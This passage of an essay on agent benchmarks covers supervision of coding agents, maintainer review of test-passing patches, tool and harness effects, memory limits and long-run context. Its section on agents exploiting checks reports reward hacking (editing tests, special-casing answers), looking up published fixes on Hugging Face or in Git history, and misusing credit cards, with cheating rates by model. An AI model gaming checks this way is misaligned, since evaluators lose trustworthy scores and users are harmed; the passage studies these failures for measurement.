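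The API line also conflicts with Anthropic's own averages. Across all the API records, the success rate was 49% and the average job would have taken a person 1.7 hours, so success was already below 50% at about half of the 3.5-hour horizon. The most likely explanation is that each kind of task counts as one point when the line is fitted, however many records it covers, while common tasks count for more in the averages. Weighting the line by traffic might well produce a much shorter horizon from the same data.

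Claude's judgement of its own success is also weaker evidence than a test. Anthropic compared the classifier with a human researcher on a small set of transcripts and describes its measures as directionally accurate but not exact. A transcript often ends when the user leaves, which may be because the patch worked or because they gave up.

The 19-hour figure depends on extending the line far beyond the typical conversation, which involved a job of about 3.1 hours. When a line is nearly flat, a tiny change in its slope greatly changes where it crosses 50%. If success starts at 70% and drops by one point for each extra hour of human work, the line reaches 50% at 20 hours. If it drops by 0.8 points an hour, it reaches 50% at 25 hours, and if it drops by 1.25 points, at 16 hours. METR fits a different kind of curve, so the two methods could give different horizons even with identical data.

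The comparison between Claude.ai and the API is more informative than either comparison with METR, because Claude judged both and Anthropic fitted both lines in the same way. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, even though the Claude.ai jobs were longer. Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long job into smaller steps and lets the user correct the model along the way. This explanation fits the arithmetic of the 20-step job, but nobody randomly assigned jobs to Claude.ai or the API, and a whole conversation has more chances to succeed than a single reply.

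In the March edition, which used February 2026 data, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 points more often than newer users. Comparing only conversations about the same narrow kind of task reduced the difference to about 3 points, and adding controls for the model, country and type of use brought it to 4. The longer-standing users may have learned to work with Claude, but the comparison also leaves out everyone who tried it, failed and cancelled their account. Either way, experience with the product accounts for only a few points, a small part of the difference in success between Claude.ai and the API.

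### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents fall between chat products and benchmark runs, because the harness runs the loop but a person can watch, refuse an action or interrupt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Logged approvals are therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the work.

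Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by around their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, during about 9% of the stretches of work that follow a prompt, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent proceed and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action.

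In 32% of interruptions, people provided missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of those stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for a password or other access. Nobody can answer during a benchmark run, so the model has to guess unless the evaluator settled the matter beforehand.

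Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

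Someone who writes a benchmark task has already decided what to build and how to tell when it works, decisions that users mostly make themselves. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can do a well-specified job alone, but much weaker evidence that it could have worked out which job to do.

In the same study, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. A classifier rated each user's knowledge of the task from the transcript. Sessions with users rated as novices reached at least partial success 77% of the time, but only 15% reached "verified" success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. For users rated intermediate or better, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. The novices' rate differed by 62 percentage points between the two definitions, but was only 13 to 18 points below that of more expert users under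 either definition.

In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. One would expect a knowledgeable supervisor to matter most in these sessions. Anthropic adjusted the comparison for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors, but the expertise ratings may still exaggerate the effect. They were based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that was going badly for other reasons could make the user look less expert.

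How much people steer also depends on the product they use. In the June edition of the *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent product for office work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's larger models, but the difference in delegation remained among sessions on the mid-sized Sonnet models. Usage statistics for "Claude" thus combine very different amounts of human work, even for the same model and kind of output.

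### When a person lowers the score

This usage data comes from people who chose their own tools and tasks. Experiments avoid this self-selection, and one of the clearest found that adding a person made the result far worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

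When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%. A user may leave out the symptom that matters, or fail to pick the right suggestion from several in the reply. The models date from 2024 and the task is very different from repairing software, so the size of the drop won't carry over. But the drop does refute the assumption that any user working with a model will do at least as well as the model alone.

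Some benchmarks try to include the person by having a second model play the user. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer has private instructions, such as to exchange an order only if a particular size is available, and reveals them over the conversation. The agent can look up and change records, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each shop task eight times, it had a less than 25% chance of succeeding every time.

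A successor, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gives tools to the customer as well as the agent. An agent troubleshooting a mobile phone may have to talk the customer through changing a setting that only the customer can reach. Agents scored significantly lower than in a version where they controlled everything themselves, so having to work through a person can make a task harder.

Simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but a τ-bench score depends on the model playing the customer as well as on the model being tested and its harness. The simulated customer may be unusually patient or articulate. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and those conversations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Evaluators who want to know how well the public can use a product still have to test it with real users.

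### Passing the tests and getting the patch accepted

The person's last job is to decide whether the work is good enough. SWE-bench uses the repository's own tests for this, and METR (2026) checked how often the software's maintainers would agree with the test results. Its March study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for faults. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

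Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because maintainers disagree and standards change, METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect. If the maintainers approved a system's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and without it they were 35 points below. By METR's counts, the five models passed the tests on an average of about 56% of the 95 issues, so without the adjustment the maintainers would have accepted a patch on only about 21%. That is somewhat over a third of the patches that passed, compared with two thirds of the human-written patches.

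The reviewers rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else in the software or failed to fix the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI systems still scored only roughly half of their test scores.

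Part of the gap comes from the setup. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer's comments to respond to, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality. It also helped the agents by removing their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The study covers one harness and models that are now more than a year old, so the 24 points shouldn't be subtracted from current scores. It does show that SWE-bench's "resolved" is a lower standard than a maintainer's approval.

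Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes in a review of coding benchmarks that developers write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different repair that works equally well. For example, a test might look for the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the bug report. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This suggests that false rejections were less common than false acceptances in the sample, though with only 27 issues, the true rate of false rejections could easily be several times higher.

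METR connects its result to an experiment from early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI. The best models of the time could already complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. If many of their patches passed the tests but needed repair before anyone could use them, the slowdown is a little less surprising.

### Agents that exploit the check

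Those patches failed review although the agents had mostly tried to do the job. An agent can also pass a test without doing the job at all, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In the date library, the agent could edit the failing test to expect the wrong date, or make the function return the right answer only for 31 January. A program that checks only whether all tests passed would accept either change.

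To find this kind of cheating, a person or another model has to read the record of the run. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used language models to search the logs for behaviour that didn't show up in the scores. The group built common software for running agents on many machines at once and completed 21,730 runs, varying the model and the harness separately. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000.

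Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. An agent that looks up the answer gets credit for an ability it may not have. Other agents misused credit cards when booking flights. A check on the booking alone would miss the harm of charging the wrong card, so the score might be accurate about the booking and still be a poor guide to whether anyone should leave the system unsupervised.

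NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first problem "solution contamination," which means that the agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its bugs are real and old, and the official repairs are public. An agent with internet access may be able to find the patch that the maintainers accepted. Nobody would object if a person in a chat did the same, since a user with a broken library wants it fixed and doesn't care who thought of the repair. In a test, looking up the patch is cheating only because the evaluator wants to know what the system would do with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

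Counts of cheating depend on how well reviewers detect it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating when the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to read the full record of each run, and it tested this monitor on examples that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute presents its rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but it also warns that its search may have missed some.

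The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the most recent comparison across models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

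Even the low rates of cheating can add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents "meet chances like these many times a day in ordinary work". If we make the same doubtful assumption of independence as for the 20-step job, a system that cheats at 4.1% of opportunities has a 65% chance of cheating at least once in 25 opportunities. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance is 18%.

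These percentages can't be subtracted from a benchmark score, because Gray Swan's scenarios test whether an agent will take an opportunity to cheat, and an ordinary benchmark may offer many such opportunities or hardly any. The harness matters too, because an agent can't edit a test file it has no permission to change. But the spread between models makes some comparisons unreliable. If one system's model cheats in half of Gray Swan's scenarios and another's almost never does, similar scores on a benchmark with an exploitable check may reflect quite different amounts of finished work.

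An evaluator who finds cheating also has to decide how to score it. Suppose a system passes 60 tasks out of 100, and the evaluator finds from the logs that it cheated on five of those 60. Counting the five as failures gives 55%, but the system might have solved some of them honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Its honest score is therefore between 55% and 60%, or lower if the log review missed other cases. Rerunning the five tasks without the shortcut would narrow the range, but the system would then be tested in a slightly different environment from the one used for the other 95.

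## Tools and the machine they run on

Evaluators can cut off internet access to stop an agent from looking up a published answer, but this also removes a tool the agent would have in ordinary use. If the date-library agent can search the web, it can check how other libraries add a month to 31 January, and its score is then a weaker measure of the model's knowledge of dates. Evaluators face a similar choice with other tools.

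A model with a search tool can look up a fact it would have misremembered, so its score depends more on how well it searches and on which pages the search engine returns. A model that can run code can find the number of days between two dates with one line of Python instead of counting through the leap years. Other tools are necessary to complete a task. No model can deliver a band's stage plan as a PDF without a way to write files, and the date-library agent can't discover that its second patch broke another function without a way to run tests.

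### Scores with and without tools

Some developers publish a model's scores both with and without tools. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists Anthropic's published results for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. The model scored 73% without tools and 92% with them on Chartography, a benchmark about charts. The table adds the same post's figures for BenchCAD, a benchmark on computer-aided design, and older results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The software company Vellum copied those older results from Anthropic's release table for Fable 5.1.

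| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | 92% | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Best earlier Claude model | 49% | 65% | 31% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 83% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
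| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

On all three benchmarks, the model that did better without tools gained fewer points from them. On Chartography and BenchCAD, tools eliminated almost the same share of errors for both models, so the stronger model gained less because it had fewer errors to begin with. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools eliminated a smaller share of errors for the stronger model, Fable 5.1, possibly because it already knew some of the facts that Opus 5 had to look up.

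Tools narrow the gap between models. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools but by only 1.4 with them. With 2,500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, so the 1.4-point lead could easily be chance, while the 4.3-point lead probably isn't. Vellum considers the score without tools more informative because it separates the models better. That is reasonable for someone studying the models, but the 1.4-point lead matters more to a buyer whose system will have web search.

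The label "with tools" can also cover other parts of the test setup. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the score rose from 56.8% without tools to 64.7% with them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the test setup, lists web search, page fetching, code execution and automatic shortening of the context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Some of the 7.9-point gain may come from the model being able to use more tokens. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had another model read every transcript, so that answers copied from such sites could be marked wrong. A laboratory that used a different search engine or blocked fewer sites would be running a different test under the same label.

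The gap can be much larger when the input is a document. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 requests about real PDF files, Claude Fable 5 had a strict pass rate of 29.8%, as thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It reached 72.7% in an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. The 29.8% may reflect a stricter standard than the other two figures, and the harness also differed, so the rise of about 15 points from 72.7% to 87.6% is a better estimate of what Python added.

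### How much of the work the tools do

A tool can also do so much that the model hardly matters. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent must fetch trade records page by page from a mock data service, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned set. The service is designed to fail sometimes, to test whether the agent copes.

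The harness that came with the benchmark retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model only had to fill in a few blanks. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the group later ran seven models on one of the tasks in this harness, all seven submitted byte-for-byte identical data.

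The group then gave those jobs back to the models and compared the submissions with the true records. They used the F1 score,

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

where p is the share of submitted records that are correct and r is the share of the correct records that the agent submitted. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored a perfect 1 on the task. GPT-4o dropped to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B to zero.

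Those zeros don't show that the weaker models were bad at handling faults, because taking away help also meant that the models had to copy every cleaned record into their final call. GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything. In other runs, Llama fetched most of the rows but submitted an empty set because it failed to copy the records.

Models can't write out every row when a task has too many records. One ComtradeBench task has 750 correct rows at about 54 tokens each, so a full answer needs roughly 40,000 tokens. The group allowed 6,000 tokens of output, or 12,000 for reasoning models. Six thousand tokens are enough for 111 rows, so recall can't exceed 0.15 and F1 can't exceed 0.26, however good the model is. With 12,000 tokens, F1 can't exceed 0.46. Fable 5, which averaged 0.974 on the benchmark's main tasks, scored 0.043 on this one. An agent that could save the cleaned rows to a file and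 submit the file would not face this limit, and the group left the task out of its main results for this reason.

Error messages are part of a tool too. GPT-4o began by requesting page 0 from the data service, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as worth retrying, as it did for temporary faults. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it sent the identical request between four and nine times, gave up and submitted no data. This is partly a fair test of GPT-4o, because a better model recovers from a misleading message. But an evaluator might well have raised GPT-4o's score just by correcting the message.

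### Three ways to offer the same action

Suppose the agent needs to change line 42 of the helper file in the date library. The harness can accept the edit in several formats, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Format | What the model writes | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Structured call | The tool's name and labelled inputs, usually in JSON, a standard data format | An unescaped quotation mark makes the JSON invalid; an input is missing; the harness ignores all but the first of several calls |
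| Text to be parsed | An ordinary reply containing a line such as "Action: replace line 42 with…" | The model words the line slightly differently, or adds a comment, and the harness can't find the action |
| Shell command | A command that the machine runs exactly as typed | Quotation marks end in the wrong place; the edit matches nothing but reports no error; a program waits for a key that nobody will press |

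The harness can check a structured call before running it. If the call has a word where the line number should be, the harness can reject it and return an error explaining the problem. With a shell, the model can do almost anything without specially written tools, but it can also do damage, such as deleting the wrong folder. Parsing actions from text works even with a model that has no built-in support for tool calls, but the harness may misidentify where an action begins and ends.

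How the harness handles a model's mistake may matter more than the format. It can return the error to the model, which uses a turn, or end the run, which fails the task. If a model writes invalid JSON once in 200 calls and a run takes 20 calls, a harness that ends the run at the first error will lose nearly 10% of runs this way, while one that returns the error will lose almost none.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer, handles invalid tool calls differently depending on the setting. According to Zhang and colleagues, its structured "tool-calling" setting ends the run when a call contains invalid JSON, while its text-based "ReAct" setting lets the run continue after the same error. The tool-calling setting also silently drops every call after the first when a model makes several at once. Users could not tell any of this from the settings' names.

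### Four settings of one harness on τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in all four settings that τ-bench provides. The settings are tool calling; ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action; "act", which leaves the reasoning out; and "few-shot", which adds worked examples to the instructions. Each combination of model and setting attempted the same 15 tasks from the retail part of the benchmark once, with Claude Haiku 4.5 playing the customer throughout. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed.

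| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's task completion rate was 26.7 percentage points higher with tool calling than with ReAct. The models' ranking also changed, as GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under act but came last under ReAct.

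With 15 tasks, though, 0.267 is only four tasks. When the group repeated the Sonnet tool-calling run without changes, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of 0.133 due to chance. Most differences between neighbouring cells of the table are no larger than that. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst settings.

The evidence against ReAct is a little stronger than those separate tests suggest, because it was the worst setting for all three models. Across the models, 20 results changed between the best and worst settings, and 15 of them favoured the better setting. If the 20 were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, and choosing the extremes after seeing the scores also inflates the difference. The results are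 decent evidence that ReAct does worse on these tasks, but very weak evidence about which model is best.

Lenient handling of malformed JSON evidently wasn't enough for ReAct to do well. The experiment can't show why ReAct did poorly, because the settings differ in several ways, including how the model gets information about the tools and how much it writes per turn.

The few-shot row may also be contaminated by test tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard group found that the worked examples for τ-bench's few-shot agent overlap with the benchmark's test tasks, and dropped that agent from its analysis. The file it identified belongs to the airline part, and Zhang and colleagues used the shop part, so their examples may not have this problem. Their few-shot scores show no sign of a boost, and two of the three models scored lower than with plain tool calling. The 0.267 shift doesn't depend on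 the few-shot setting.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that 5 of the 115 shop tasks count as passed if the agent does nothing, because the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent would therefore still score about 4% if the harness broke every tool call.

### The patch that would not apply

Problems with the format of the final answer have a much larger effect. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenClaw, a harness for general computer work, could handle the kind of repairs found in SWE-bench. They collected 350 such tasks in eight programming languages and wrote an adapter, software that connects OpenClaw to the benchmark. Using the model GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 257 tasks (73.4%) with the full adapter and 67 (19.1%) with a minimal one.

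The minimal adapter put OpenClaw into the right container (an isolated machine with the repository and its tests), passed on the bug report and blocked web access. But it required the model to write out the finished patch in its last message, using the standard "diff" format. A diff lists the lines to remove and add, with their line numbers and a few unchanged lines on either side. If the model miscounts the lines, misquotes a neighbouring one or omits the final line break, the evaluator's software can reject the whole patch. The software couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, so the tests never ran on those repairs.

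The full adapter has the agent edit the files directly. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the adapter compares the repository with its original state and generates the patch. Under 1.5% of these patches failed to apply. Unlike the minimal version, the full adapter also prepares the workspace, gives every harness the same written instructions and removes stray files the agent left behind.

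The patch format may explain much of the 54-point difference. About 108 of the minimal adapter's patches could be applied, and 67 of those (62%) passed. If the other patches had applied and passed at the same rate, the score would have been 62% instead of 19%, closing 43 of the 54 points. That estimate is probably too high, because short patches for easy bugs are the easiest to type correctly. Zheng and colleagues ran each version once and warn against crediting any single component.

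Once all systems used the full adapter, the choice of harness had a smaller effect on GLM 5.1, whose scores ranged from 60.9% to 73.4% across five harnesses. Qwen 3.6-flash, a cheaper model, was more sensitive, with scores from 38.6% to 66.0%. Both ranges are much narrower than 54 points. An evaluator who saw only the 19.1% score would have concluded that GLM 5.1 was poor at repairing software, although its main difficulty was writing diffs.

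While preparing the containers, the group found that some held the answers. The repository's Git history still included changes made after the bug report, so an agent could read the official fix with a single command, even with the web blocked. Removing those later changes lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 non-Python tasks from 84.7% to 76.7%, and Kimi K2.6's by 5 points. GPT 5.5 and two others lost about a point or less. Each score comes from one run per task, so the small drops may be noise, but none of the nine models did better after the cleanup.

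### Memory limits

The amount of memory a machine has can also change a score, even when its disk contains no files that shouldn't be there. The best evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). It uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, each with a recommended amount of processing power and memory.

Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The cause was that Anthropic enforced the memory recommendations more strictly than the leaderboard's provider did. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use ended the run. The leaderboard's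 provider let containers exceed that figure temporarily.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit at all. The results it gives for three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommendation | 5.8% | – |
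| 3× the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the recommendation, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. This barely helped the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed. The task had become easier, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

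In a task called bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages. This works on a large machine, but on a small one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. Strict limits therefore favour models that write their own code, while generous limits favour those that install packages. Neither ranking is wrong, but a company that plans to run agents on small, cheap machines would learn more from the strict test.

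Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount and the limit, set far enough apart to absorb spikes in use but close enough that the score is about the same at either end. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 it suggests a limit of three times the benchmark's recommended amount, but the right multiple will differ for other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where Anthropic made 10 attempts at each of 227 problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, presumably because fixing a bug in a library seldom needs much memory. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

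Conditions outside the container may matter too. Anthropic's staff had the impression, which they didn't test, that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the API responds more slowly when it is busy and slow replies use up an agent's time limit. They advise repeating a test at different hours and on different days.

Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. In the results thezvi lists for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version, Fable 5.2 scored 67.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, a difference of only 1.2 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 58.2% comes from the public leaderboard, where the machines may differ from Anthropic's. That score is 9.4 points below Fable 5.2's, a larger gap than the 6-point range in the memory experiment, so memory alone probably doesn't explain it unless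 the newer tasks need much more memory than the old ones.

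## Context, planning and stopping in a long run

The agent repairing the date library needs about a dozen turns, but a run of a hundred turns can fail in ways that a short one rarely does. The record of the run can outgrow the model's context window. The model can also keep to a plan that made sense only at the start, or stop before finishing the work. Each harness handles these problems differently, and evaluators add their own limits on tokens, turns and time.

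### How the record grows

Because the harness sends the record to the model again at every turn, the amount of text the model processes grows much faster than the number of turns. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up P tokens and each turn adds g tokens to the record, a run of n turns processes

input tokens = nP + g · n(n − 1)/2

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured values close to P = 7,000 and g = 700 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with one of their models. At those values, 12 turns total about 130,000 tokens and 100 turns total about 4.2 million, which is 32 times as many tokens for roughly eight times as many turns.

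Providers can reduce the computation spent on repeated text. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex adds new material to the end of the record and avoids changing what came before, so that OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation. But the repeated text still counts toward any token budget that includes input.

Each call is also limited by the model's *context window*, the most text it can handle at once. At 700 tokens a turn, the record would overflow a window of 131,000 tokens after about 177 turns, and much sooner if the agent printed a few large files. The harness then has to end the run, cut old material or replace it with a summary.

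Plans can also go out of date in a long run. An agent might write a three-step plan on turn 2, before it learns that two other functions depend on the helper file. The plan stays in the record and keeps steering the model towards a repair that will break those functions.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two common rules for ending a run. Under the simpler one, the run ends when the model replies in plain text without calling a tool. The harness can't check anything first, and a model that writes "Now I'll run the tests" but doesn't make the call ends the run by accident. Under the other rule, the model calls a special tool to finish, so the harness can first check, for example, whether a background job is still running.

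### Four ways to run the loop

The simplest design uses only the basic agent loop, in which the agent acts, reads the result and repeats. METR calls this ReAct, after the 2022 paper *ReAct*. In τ-bench, the name also implies a particular text format for the actions.

METR's other standard harness, Triframe, puts several model calls behind each action:

1. An adviser reads the record and suggests a strategy.
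2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The harness executes only the proposal with the highest rating, then starts again.

Suppose the agent's second patch breaks another function in the date library. A ReAct agent does whatever the model writes next, which might be another hasty edit. In Triframe, one actor might propose that edit, another undoing the patch, and a third reading the broken function first. The raters can reject the hasty edit before the agent makes it, though the extra calls use more tokens.

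Codex is a simple loop with more elaborate instructions. It gives the model a shell, a tool for keeping a written plan, and messages describing the folder it is working in and what it may do there. When the record of the run passes a certain size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin explains that part of this version is encrypted, so an evaluator reading the log can't see everything the model retained.

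The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. OpenAI calls everything between the user's request and that message one "turn", which may include hundreds of model responses. A limit of 40 turns would therefore mean something different under OpenAI's definition than under the one most evaluators use.

Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Its elaborate instructions include one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In Liu and Han's experiments, the step limit applied only to the main conversation, so subagents' calls did not count toward it.

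### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering into Claude Code and Codex than METR has put into its general-purpose harnesses. If models perform better in these products, METR's time horizon estimates are too low. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its enlarged task set. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in its ReAct harness and GPT-5 in its Triframe harness.

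METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both horizons each time. This shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of these samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

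The comparison slightly favours METR's harnesses. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for that model. METR also changed the products slightly, adding messages that showed the agent how many tokens it had left and retries for API requests that timed out. It rescored runs in which the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

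Another possible explanation was that the products needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of harness. When METR plotted each system's results against the tokens used, those for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore measured that system again with 32 million tokens, four times the original limit, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

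The transcripts suggested other reasons:

- GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who didn't exist, offering for example to commit its changes "if you want".
- In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, realised at step 4 that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.
- In a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. It did this in several runs.

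METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and often check on the work. This explanation fits Codex's stopping rule well. A user can accept the offer to commit the changes, or ask for another approach after noticing a bad solution at step 4. In METR's test, nobody was there to do either. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early might moderately improve the products' results.

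GPT-5 may also have been the wrong model for Codex, since OpenAI had a version called GPT-5-Codex. METR thinks this version could plausibly do better, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon. An earlier test gives some support for this doubt. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and less than an hour in Codex. The two task sets were not identical, but even a model named after Codex evidently did not need Codex to do well.

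These tests are good evidence that METR wasn't missing a large improvement for the models of late 2025, but they don't show that harness design is unimportant. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that one model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points depending on whether it ran in a plain loop or in one of two designs with separate planners.

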